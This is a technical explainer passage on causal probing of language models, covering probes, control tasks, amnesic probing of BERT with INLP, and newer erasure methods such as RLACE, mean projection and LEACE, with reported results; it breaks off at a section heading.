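# Causal probing of language models: using trained probes to test which features a model relies on

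## What causal probing is and what it tries to find out

Causal probing is a method for finding out which features of a text a language model relies on when it produces an output. A feature is an attribute that people can name and label, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the feature from the numbers the model computes internally. They then use the probe to remove or change the feature inside the model and check whether the output changes. This edit tests whether the model uses the feature, while the older practice of only reading it shows just that the information is present.

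Much of the work so far concerns grammar in BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that predicts masked words in a sentence. Grammar suits the method because linguists already know which features determine the right answer, so experimenters can check whether the model relies on the features it should.

### Reading a feature from a representation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe how this works in a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. Each token starts out as a vector from a lookup table. Every layer then adds two corrections to that vector, one from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which treats each token separately.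 Leaving out some rescaling, the update for layer l is

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

The vector h for one token at one layer is that token's representation, also called an embedding, an activation or a hidden state. In the standard version of BERT it has 768 numbers, and the model recomputes it at each of 12 layers. Because attention mixes information across the sentence, a verb's representation can carry information about a subject several words back.

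None of the 768 numbers comes with a label, and the information about a feature usually lies spread over many of them. To find it, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, stores the representation of a chosen token at a chosen layer, and pairs each stored vector with its label. The model stays frozen throughout, meaning that its weights do not change and only the probe learns. For a feature with two values, a linear probe is a logistic regression:

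P(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a vector of the same length as h, b is a single number, and w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b to make the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The probe predicts plural when the score w·h + b is above zero and singular when it is below zero, so w defines a direction in the space of representations, and the boundary between the two predictions is flat and perpendicular to w. Most later methods for editing a representation use this geometry. For a feature with more than two values, the probe computes one score per value, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

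A nonlinear probe replaces the single direction with a small neural network. With one hidden layer, it computes softmax(W2 · ReLU(W1 · h)), where W1 and W2 are learned matrices and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Its boundaries can be curved. For either kind of probe, the researcher reports accuracy on examples held out of training.

Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to use. Davies and Khakzar (2024) collect the arguments in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. A network that classifies has to make its classes linearly separable by the last layer, which favours linear probes there. Earlier layers need not do the same, and a linear probe will miss whatever they encode nonlinearly. However, a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. Davies and Khakzar's extreme example is an image-captioning system built by training a language model on top of a frozen image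 encoder. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but its fluent captions are not evidence that the encoder has learned to write English.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, a language model older than BERT, for part of speech, with 45 possible tags. They also built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary is given a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. For example, "cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these random assignments, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised them word by word.

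The informative measure is the control-task gap, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. (Hewitt and Liang call it selectivity, but research on interventions uses that word for something else.) Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but could memorise far more, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units widened the gap to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the gap instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had the larger gap, 31.4 points.

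One limit of control tasks is that control accuracy depends on the representations the probe receives as well as on its capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated control tasks on a randomised model, and control accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods it compared. This is probably because memorising a tag for each word requires recognising the word, which some representations make easier than others. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task therefore describes the probe and the representations together. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit features of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to features of whole sentences.

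Even a probe that passes every such check shows only that the feature is encoded, meaning that one can read it from the representation, and not that it is used, meaning that the model's output depends on that encoding. Belinkov traces the problem to the set-up, in which researchers train the model and the probe separately, and the model's task plays no part once they have extracted the representations. The later layers may never use what the probe found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of information left over from earlier processing.

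In an experiment that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a given linguistic feature had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the feature from the models' representations. A model can evidently encode a feature that does not help with its training task.

Early attempts to test directly whether models use the features that probes find gave mixed results. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a language model's representations in the direction indicated by a probe for subject-verb agreement, and the model got better at sentences designed to test agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features that a model uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed features from BERT, a procedure they named amnesic probing, and found that removing a feature could have little effect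 on the model's predictions even when a probe could read it easily. These results are compatible, since a model may use one encoded feature and ignore another, but they mean that probe accuracy alone does not show whether a model uses a feature.

### Editing the representation

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example of a causal probing experiment on the number of the subject, using the sentence "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door." BERT has to fill the masked position, and the experimenters compare the probabilities it gives to "locks" and "lock".

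1. Run the model on many sentences of this kind and extract the representation h of the masked token at a chosen layer.
2. Train a probe to predict from h whether the subject is singular or plural.
3. Take the representation of a test sentence and edit it, with the probe as a guide, to produce an altered vector ĥ.
4. Put ĥ in the place of h, let the remaining layers finish the forward pass as usual, and compare the output with the output of the unedited run.

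If BERT gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock" before the edit and a lower one after it, the altered part of the representation affected the prediction. Researchers usually summarize the effect over a whole test set as the drop in accuracy that the edit causes.

The edit can have one of two aims. Concept removal is meant to leave no readable trace of the feature, while a counterfactual intervention is meant to switch it to another value, here from singular to plural. Suppose the probe's score w·h + b for "The boy with the keys" is −2, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.12 for plural. A counterfactual intervention might move the score to +2, raising that probability to 0.88. Removal would aim for a score of 0, where the probe gives singular and plural equal probability, and any other probe for the feature should be equally unable to distinguish them. Canby and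 colleagues borrow notation from causal inference, writing do(Z = z') for switching a feature Z to a new value z' and do(Z = 0) for removing it.

Removing a feature does not require choosing a new value for it, but the result may not correspond to any possible input. Canby and colleagues point out that switching a subject's number has a natural reading in English, since "boy" becomes "boys", but no English noun lacks grammatical number. After a removal, the later layers may therefore receive a kind of vector that no sentence would produce, and the output could change because the vector is unusual rather than because the feature is missing.

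The word "counterfactual" also overstates what the method does. In the strict sense used by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work shaped modern causal inference, a counterfactual is what would have happened in one particular case if a single variable had been different. Computing it requires a full causal model of the case, in which one holds the background conditions fixed, sets the variable to its new value and recomputes everything that follows from it. Causal probing has such a model only from the edited layer onwards, where the output after the edit is exactly what the network computes from ĥ. There is no guarantee that ĥ is the vector the network would have produced for a sentence that differed only in subject number. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) uses the word in a looser sense,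 to mean an altered version that resembles the original in every aspect except one, and describes its method as an approximation of the counterfactual.

### Task-causal and spurious features

In the sentence about the boy, both nouns have a grammatical number, but only the number of "boy" determines the correct verb form. A careless reader might make the verb agree with "keys" instead, because "keys" is right next to it.

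Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, state this distinction as a model of how the data for a task come about. Call the features that determine the correct answer Zc and all the others Ze. A text x and its correct answer y then arise as

x ~ P(x | Zc, Ze)

y ~ P(y | Zc)

where the sign ~ means "drawn from". The text depends on both kinds of feature, since "keys" appears in the sentence just as "boy" does, but the correct answer depends only on Zc. The features in Zc are task-causal. Those in Ze are spurious; Davies and colleagues, like Canby and colleagues, also call them environmental.

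Whether a feature is task-causal or spurious can depend on the task. Davies and colleagues give the example "orangutans are primates". The number of the subject is task-causal if the task is to conjugate the verb, but spurious if the task is to name the category that orangutans belong to, since the category is the same in "an orangutan is a ...".

Using spurious features (Ze) helps a model only if they are related to the correct answer (y). An unobserved confounder, which Davies and colleagues write as S, can create that relationship. The topic of a text could be such a confounder. For instance, a passage about crowds will tend to have plural nouns throughout, so the noun nearest the verb often has the same number as the subject. A model trained on such text could go by the nearest noun, be right most of the time, and fail when the two nouns differ in number. Which features a model relies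 on matters in practice because a model that relies on task-causal features is more likely to stay accurate when the data changes.

In the experiments of Canby and colleagues, who drew their test sentences from Wikipedia, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.62% of the time. Probes of its last layer at the masked position predicted the subject's grammatical number with 99.4% accuracy and the distracting noun's with 88.4% accuracy. Both features are therefore encoded where the model chooses the verb, but neither the model's accuracy nor the probes' shows which one the choice depends on. To find out, one has to edit each feature in turn.

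The table lists the four possible combinations of results and how one could interpret each if the edits were clean, meaning that each edit completely changed its target feature and nothing else.

| Switching the number of "boy" | Switching the number of "keys" | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Verb changes | Verb stays | The model relies on the subject, as English grammar requires. |
| Verb changes | Verb changes | The model relies on both nouns and is at risk when they disagree. |
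| Verb stays | Verb changes | The model relies on the distracting noun and is right only when that noun matches the subject. |
| Verb stays | Verb stays | The model uses neither encoding at this layer and token, or can get the same information elsewhere. |

In practice, results are a matter of degree, because an edit shifts probabilities and may change the model's choice of verb in some sentences but not others. Davies and colleagues therefore turn the comparison into a competence score, which measures how closely a model's answers under such edits match those a causal model of the task predicts.

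The last row is the hardest to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove that a feature is unused, since the model may hold a redundant copy of it or reach the same answer another way. The model may also rely on a feature that no one thought to probe for. The method tests only features that a researcher has chosen and labelled in advance, and a model need not organise language the way linguists do.

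The other rows also depend on the assumption that edits are clean. An edit aimed at "keys" that also damages the encoding of "boy" will change the verb even in a model that ignores "keys". An edit aimed at "boy" that leaves part of the encoding intact may not change the verb, so the model will appear not to rely on the subject. Researchers use "completeness" for how thoroughly an edit changes its target feature and "selectivity" for how well it leaves other features unchanged. Even when an edit is both complete and selective, Davies and Khakzar note that if removing either of two features has the same effect on the output, the experiment cannot show which one is responsible.

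### When the probe relies on the wrong feature

The same spurious correlation in the data can mislead both the model and the probe, so the two cases are easy to confuse. Whether BERT relies on the grammatical number of "keys" depends on how it chooses its verbs, while whether the probe relies on it depends on how that classifier, trained afterwards on a few labelled sentences or on many thousands, learned to tell singular subjects from plural ones.

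The probe and the model can use different information. Suppose that BERT relies only on the subject's number, but the two nouns in the probe's training sentences mostly agree in number. The probe may then learn a direction that mixes the encodings of both nouns, since either encoding gives the right answer for most of the examples. An edit along that direction alters the encoded number of "keys" as well as that of "boy". The experimenter, believing that only the subject has changed, attributes the whole effect to it, although part of the effect might come from the other noun. It is just as possible for a model to rely on the nearest noun while a carefully trained probe detects only the subject's number.

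Researchers can partly guard against a probe that reads the wrong noun by testing it on sentences in which the two nouns differ in number, where such a probe will give wrong answers. Canby and colleagues went further with the validation probes they used to check their edits, training them on separate data selected so that the numbers of the two nouns were statistically independent. They deliberately left the correlation in the data for the probes that guided the edits, because researchers often cannot remove it in realistic settings. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same agreement task to LLaMA and the small model Pythia-70M, which predict the verb as the next word instead of filling in a mask.

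### How activation patching differs

Activation patching is another way to intervene inside a model, but unlike causal probing, it doesn't require a trained probe. As Davies and Khakzar describe it, a researcher runs the model on a source input, stores some of its activations, and copies them into the corresponding place while the model processes a target input. For the agreement task, one could copy the representation of the masked token from "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door" into the run on "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". If the preferred verb switches from "locks" to "lock", the copied vector carried information that determines the verb.

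Patching instead needs suitable pairs of inputs. To attribute the effect to subject number, the two sentences must differ in subject number and as little else as possible, because the copied vector carries over all their differences. Such minimal pairs are easy to write for English agreement but much harder to find for a feature like the topic of a long document, where changing the feature means rewriting most of the text. Causal probing can use ordinary labelled examples, which is why Canby and colleagues could work with natural sentences from Wikipedia. Its drawback is that the edited vector is calculated using a probe, whereas the patched vector is one the model computed for a real sentence.

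The two techniques can also be combined. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that copy from the source to the target only the part of a representation that lies along the directions a probe has found, leaving the rest of the target's vector unchanged. If the output then moves towards the source's value, the information along those directions is enough to influence the model. A removal experiment instead tests whether the model's performance depends on that information.

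## Removing part of speech from BERT

A part of speech is a word class such as noun, verb or determiner (the class of "the" and "a"). Knowing the class of a missing word makes the word easier to predict, because grammar often allows only one or two classes in a position. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) removed this information from BERT and counted how many words the model still predicted correctly, to test whether BERT uses it. Many later removal experiments follow the same design.

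"Amnesic Probing" removed six features from BERT, one at a time. Coarse part of speech has 12 tags, and fine part of speech has 45, which separate singular from plural nouns, for example. The 41 dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, and the 19 named-entity labels mark the names of people, places and organisations. The last two features record whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

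In the main experiment they edited the representations from the last layer, just before BERT turns them into probabilities over its vocabulary. They did this in two settings. In the unmasked setting, the input contains the word that BERT has to output, and BERT gets about 94% of words right before editing. In the masked setting, BERT has only the context, and it gets about 57% right before editing.

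### Iterative nullspace projection

The removal method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) as a way to strip gender from word vectors. It starts from a linear probe with the score w·h + b. If one sets the part of h that lies along w to zero, the score becomes b for every input, and this particular probe can no longer tell singular from plural or noun from verb. For a direction w of length 1, the edit is

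h' = h − (w·h)w = Ph, where P = I − wwᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and wwᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of w.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the probe's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out b, the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The edit subtracts 2w, which is (1.2, 1.6), and gives (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Multiplying any h by the matrix P, with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), makes the same kind of edit. Every edited vector is in the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that score 0.

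One projection is rarely enough, because other directions usually carry some of the same information. INLP therefore runs in a loop:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from the representations.
2. Project the representations onto the probe's nullspace.
3. Train a new probe on the projected representations and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most frequent label.

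The result is a single matrix, the product of all the projections:

P = Pₘ … P₂P₁

Each new probe trains on vectors that have nothing left along the earlier directions, so the direction it finds is perpendicular to them, and the product is itself a projection. For a feature with more than two values, each round removes one direction per value. Elazar and colleagues stopped once the latest probe came within one percentage point of the most-frequent-label guess. Coarse part of speech took 22 rounds of 12 directions each, or 264 directions in a space of 768. (AlterRep, a later method, uses INLP's directions to switch a feature instead of removing it.)

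INLP removes only information that a linear probe can detect. In the original experiments with word vectors, a linear probe distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after it. A small neural network could still recover gender from the edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy.

### The effect on word prediction

The table gives the results for the unmasked setting. Before any edit, BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly on the data for the first three features and 94.00% on the data for the others. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

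| Feature | Probe accuracy (most-frequent-label guess) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After removing random directions | After giving the label back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.00 (11.44) | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 (13.22) | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 (31.76) | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
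| Named entities | 93.53 (86.09) | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 (59.25) | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 83.09 (58.51) | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 percentage points, but it also removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and a model that loses that many will fail whatever they contained. The random-direction control tests for this by removing the same number of directions chosen at random. For dependency labels, the control lowered accuracy nearly as much, so only about 5 of the 87 points are specific to the directions that INLP found. The difference from the control is 44 points for fine part of speech, 28 for coarse part of speech, and 9 for named entities.

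Without this control, the raw drops in accuracy would be very misleading. In both settings, the six features rank in the same order by accuracy drop as by number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues warn against using the drops to call one feature more important than another. For dependency labels in the masked setting, the comparison with random directions is uninformative, because INLP removed 820 directions, more than the space has, and accuracy fell to 4.67% with either the probe's directions or random ones.

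Removing random directions does not rule out the possibility that the probe's directions also carry other useful information. To test this, Elazar and colleagues appended the correct label to the edited representation, as 32 extra numbers, and retrained only the output layer. If the model had lost only the label, its accuracy should return. With coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.26%, above the original 94.12%. The same retraining with labels also improves an unedited BERT by 3 to 4 points, so a full recovery means about 97% or 98%. Coarse part of speech reaches this level, fine part of speech falls somewhat short, and dependency labels fall far short, at 73.78%. INLP must therefore have removed other information along with the fine part-of-speech and dependency labels.

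Even if restoring the part-of-speech labels fully recovers accuracy, the edit may have removed other information, because the labels may make up for that loss. This is a bigger concern in the masked setting, where the correct label gives the model information about the hidden word that it could previously only infer. Accuracy in that setting rose from 56.98% before the edit to 66.49% with coarse labels restored, and a gain of that size could offset a considerable loss of other information.

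The phrase-start and phrase-end features are the clearest case of information that is encoded but not used. Probes detected both with over 83% accuracy, yet removing them from the last layer slightly improved word prediction. In the masked setting, however, accuracy fell by 0.82 points for phrase start and 1.52 for phrase end, and random removal accounted for less than half of each drop. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them in the last one.

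Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no relation to importance to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.085 (p = 0.871), where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relation. With only six features, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this result doesn't settle whether the two are related. Probe accuracies are also hard to compare across features. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy in the table, but it beats always guessing the most frequent label by only 7 points, because most words are not names. The phrase features are better evidence than the correlation that probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses a feature.

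### Which words suffered

The loss of accuracy varied widely between word classes. In the masked setting, removing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on determiners from 82.29% to 16.64% and on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%, and on verbs from 46.72% to 34.99%. After the removal, BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". Among 12,700 positions where the correct token was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

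This pattern makes sense if BERT uses word class to narrow down the candidates. English has few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves few options, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Elazar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made a narrower edit. Removing only the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered overall accuracy by 5.94 points, compared with 1.19 points for the distinction between nouns and all other words.

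Word class is close to a task-causal feature here, because grammar determines which classes can fill the gap. The study therefore gives some evidence that BERT relies on a feature it ought to use. It did not also test a spurious feature, and its probes could use anything that correlated with the labels. Elazar and colleagues mention that INLP might accidentally remove information about a word's position in the sentence, which is related to its grammatical role.

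### Removed features that become readable again

When a feature is removed at the last layer, no later layer can restore it. Elazar and colleagues also removed features from earlier layers, let the forward pass continue and trained new probes on every later layer. In the unmasked setting, the later layers largely restored part of speech. After it was removed from one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of later probes was only 5.72 to 12.69 points lower than in the unedited model. The drop was larger, 16.57 to 46.39 points, when it was removed from the upper layers.

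The results were nearly the opposite in the masked setting. After removal from layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, not far above the 31.76% from always guessing the most frequent tag.

Recovery is possible because a feature can be present in a form that no linear probe detects. Suppose two numbers in a representation encode the subject's number jointly. They are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for singular subjects and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for plural ones, each equally often. Both classes average (0, 0), so logistic regression finds no direction worth using and INLP has nothing to remove. Yet a feed-forward block in the next layer can compute

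ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b)

where a and b are the two numbers. The result is 2 for every singular subject and 0 for every plural one. Once the block adds this value to the representation, a linear probe can read the feature perfectly.

*On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) supports this explanation with an experiment on speech recognition models. It reports that after linear removal of the speaker's gender, a nonlinear probe could still read gender from the edited representations, especially in early layers. The model made gender linearly readable again in those layers, but not in the last two. In BERT, the recovered part-of-speech information may not come only from hidden nonlinear traces. In the unmasked setting, later layers may be able to recognise the word and work out its part of speech again. Elazar and colleagues also left BERT's special tokens,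 which don't represent words in the text, unedited, and attention could bring information back from them.

A small effect from editing an early layer is hard to interpret, because the feature may be unimportant there or later layers may have restored it. With that caveat, removing coarse part of speech had the largest effect at layer 11 in the unmasked setting, a drop of 40.99 points. In the masked setting, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. Earlier work had placed part of speech in BERT's lower layers because probes read it most easily there. The unmasked result suggests that the layers where a feature is easiest to read may not be where it matters most for the output.

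### Removing a feature with fewer directions

Much of the uncertainty in these results comes from the hundreds of directions that INLP removes. Later researchers looked for linear edits that also stop a linear probe from predicting a feature but remove far fewer directions.

Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (RLACE), from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treats removal as a game between a probe and a projection. With z as the correct label and h as the representation, the two compete over one quantity:

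min over w, max over P: sum of loss(z, w·Ph)

RLACE trains w to minimize the probe's prediction error and the projection P, which can remove only k directions, to maximize the error of even the best probe. INLP instead removes the direction most useful to the current probe, which is not necessarily the one whose removal would most increase probes' error. For logistic regression, RLACE's minimax problem has no closed-form solution. RLACE therefore replaces the set of allowed projections with a larger, smoother set of matrices, alternates small improvements to w and P, and ends with a matrix close to a true projection.

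In a test on short biographies, a linear probe could read a person's gender from BERT with 99.32% accuracy. Removing a single direction with RLACE brought this down to 52.48%, roughly what guessing achieves, while INLP needed about 100 directions. The cost to other information differed too. A classifier that predicted the person's profession from the same representations went from 79.14% to 78.86% after RLACE, but to 71.94% after 100 rounds of INLP. (Canby and colleagues later measured how completely both methods remove a feature.)

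There is an even simpler way to choose the direction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection, which computes the average representation for each value of the feature and removes the direction from one average to the other:

d = mean(plural) − mean(singular)

This can work in one step where INLP needs several. In the toy example, suppose (2, 1) is now the gap d between the two averages and the probe's direction is again (0.6, 0.8). After INLP's first projection, the averages still differ by (0.8, −0.6), which the next probe can use. Removing the direction (2, 1) instead makes the averages equal.

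On the gender task, mean projection did about as well against linear probes as INLP, which needed 10 to 15 rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues then added random projections after their mean projection and got the same side effects on the word vectors as INLP. INLP's later rounds therefore seem to do mostly untargeted damage. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few extreme vectors can pull a class's average away from most of the class.

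### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that some linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average representation differs between values of the feature. Making these averages equal is therefore necessary and sufficient to remove the feature linearly. The theorem holds for convex losses, including the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression.

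The first half has a short proof. Take any linear probe with weights W and bias b. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average representation, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Hence

E[loss(Wh + b, z)] ≥ E[loss(Wμ_z + b, z)]

where E means the average over the data and μ_z is the average representation of class z. If all the μ_z equal the overall average μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives the same output, Wμ + b, for every input. No linear probe can therefore do better than the best constant guess.

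The guarantee covers a probe's loss, but not every other measure of its performance. In the example with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for singular, the two classes have the same average, but a boundary that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies 75% of cases correctly. Logistic regression would not find this boundary, because it minimises cross-entropy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that equal averages do not force every linear probe's AUROC to the chance level of 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other.

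Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear one, allowing for a constant shift, that changes the representations least on average. It has an exact formula:

r(h) = h − A⁺QA(h − μ)

The matrix A rescales the centred representations so that they vary equally in all directions and without correlations between them. Q then picks out the part that covaries with the labels, A⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from h. For a feature with two values it reduces to

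r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d

where d is the gap between the averages and w is the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE thus uses the probe's direction to decide how much to subtract and the gap between the averages to decide in which direction. With d = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w·d is 2, so a vector that scores 2 relative to the overall average loses exactly one d.

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on unmasked BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the representations, the number of independent dimensions in which they vary, by 360, and a probe could still predict the tags better than guessing the most frequent one. LEACE reduced the rank by 17. Its effect on word prediction was mild up to layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. The 2021 unmasked result also peaked at layer 11, but Belrose and colleagues' own INLP run peaked at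 layer 6.

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to deal with recovery. In a procedure called concept scrubbing, they fitted and applied an edit at every layer in turn, so that each edit also removed whatever had become readable again since the previous one. They tried this on next-word models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. For LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal had no measurable effect. An older method, which also guarantees equal averages but doesn't correct for correlated dimensions as LEACE does, raised the error to 3.24. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the method, even when both methods remove all linear traces. They conclude that the older method would have overstated the role of part of speech.

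Some of the LEACE results also look too large. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits from ignoring context and predicting from overall token frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech should still get some use from context, so the repeated edits probably did other damage.

None of these methods removes nonlinear traces. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended the game between probe and projection to certain nonlinear probes, but other kinds of nonlinear probe could still recover the erased concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports near-random accuracy for nonlinear probes of gender in some configurations. However, its method erases more strongly when it keeps fewer dimensions, which again risks collateral damage.

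How much this matters depends on whether models use the nonlinear traces. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied concept scrubbing to translation and semantic parsing models. It concluded from the results of removing all syntactic features at once that most of the syntax the models use is linearly encoded. However, it checked the edits directly with linear probes, which could not have detected nonlinear traces.

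### The 2025 re-examination

The 2021 conclusions were based on INLP, and for several years nobody repeated the full experiment, with its controls, using the more precise methods. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) did so in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* for dependency labels and both kinds of part of speech, but could not obtain the data for the other three features.

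Their results for unmasked BERT appear below. Cosine similarity compares a representation before and after the edit, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The figures in brackets are accuracies after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any edit was 94.12%.

| | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
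| Directions removed, INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Directions removed, mean projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Loss of rank (from 739), INLP | 629 | 617 | 198 |
| Loss of rank (from 739), LEACE | 31 | 34 | 9 |
| Cosine similarity, INLP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, mean projection | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Cosine similarity, LEACE | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Words correct (%), INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
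| Words correct (%), mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| Words correct (%), LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

Mean projection and LEACE disturbed the representations far less than INLP, and linear probes could recover almost as little afterwards as they could after INLP. For fine part of speech, probe accuracy fell from about 90% to 16.66% with mean projection and 16.28% with LEACE, slightly above the 13.22% achieved by always guessing the most frequent label. The random-direction control also became much more informative, because removing 45 random directions hardly affects BERT. Nearly the whole drop after a targeted edit is therefore specific to the directions removed.

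With INLP, two of the three features, dependency labels and fine part of speech, failed the control. Random removal did more damage than targeted removal, the reverse of the 2021 result. The change was largest for fine part of speech, where random removal left 56.47% of words correct in 2021 but only 4.86% in 2025. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to random factors in INLP's training, which led it to remove 765 directions instead of 585. They regard the dependency result as essentially reproduced because accuracy collapsed in every condition. That reading is generous, because a comparison that reverses between runs is not evidence that BERT uses the feature.

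The main claim still holds with the two more precise methods. Removing any of the three features with either method hurt word prediction clearly more than removing random directions did, in both the unmasked and the masked setting. For example, when mean projection removed fine part of speech, masked accuracy fell from 56.98% to 34.20%, compared with 56.69% for the random control. BERT's last-layer predictions therefore depend on directions that encode part of speech and grammatical role.

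The effects were much smaller with later methods. In 2021, removing coarse part of speech caused a drop of 32 points in the unmasked setting, but the drop is 7 points with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. For dependency labels, the drop shrank from 87 points to 15 and 7, respectively. The order also changed, and removing fine part of speech now has a larger effect than removing dependency labels.

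Giving the labels back brought accuracy to between 96.58% and 96.83% for all three features with the newer methods, while INLP reached only 87.06% for dependency labels. This comparison between methods is useful, but the gains Dobrzeniecka and colleagues calculate from it are not, because most of the apparent gain of over 95 points must come from retraining. Their test set-up changed the output layer, so accuracy was near zero before retraining.

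The finding about function words partly held up. Determiners, conjunctions and pronouns still lost the most, but particles (such as the "to" in "to go"), which had lost 77.66 points in the masked experiment of 2021, lost nothing with mean projection or LEACE. New percentages such as 80.00 and 44.44 suggest that some classes had very few test words, so the differences between classes may not be reliable.

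The new experiment only indirectly supports the claim that probe accuracy does not track importance, because it did not include the phrase features. Probes predicted fine and coarse part of speech about equally well, at 90.04% and 92.44%, but removing the fine tags with mean projection lowered BERT's accuracy four times as much as removing the coarse tags. All the reported figures come from single runs on one model, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say repeated runs gave similar results.

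## Switching relative clauses and subject number in BERT

Removing a feature tests whether predictions get worse without it, but almost any damage to a representation makes predictions worse. Switching a feature to another value allows a more specific test, because experimenters can work out beforehand which way the predictions should move. Subject-verb agreement suits this test well because the verb has only two forms, singular and plural.

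### Correcting number in an LSTM

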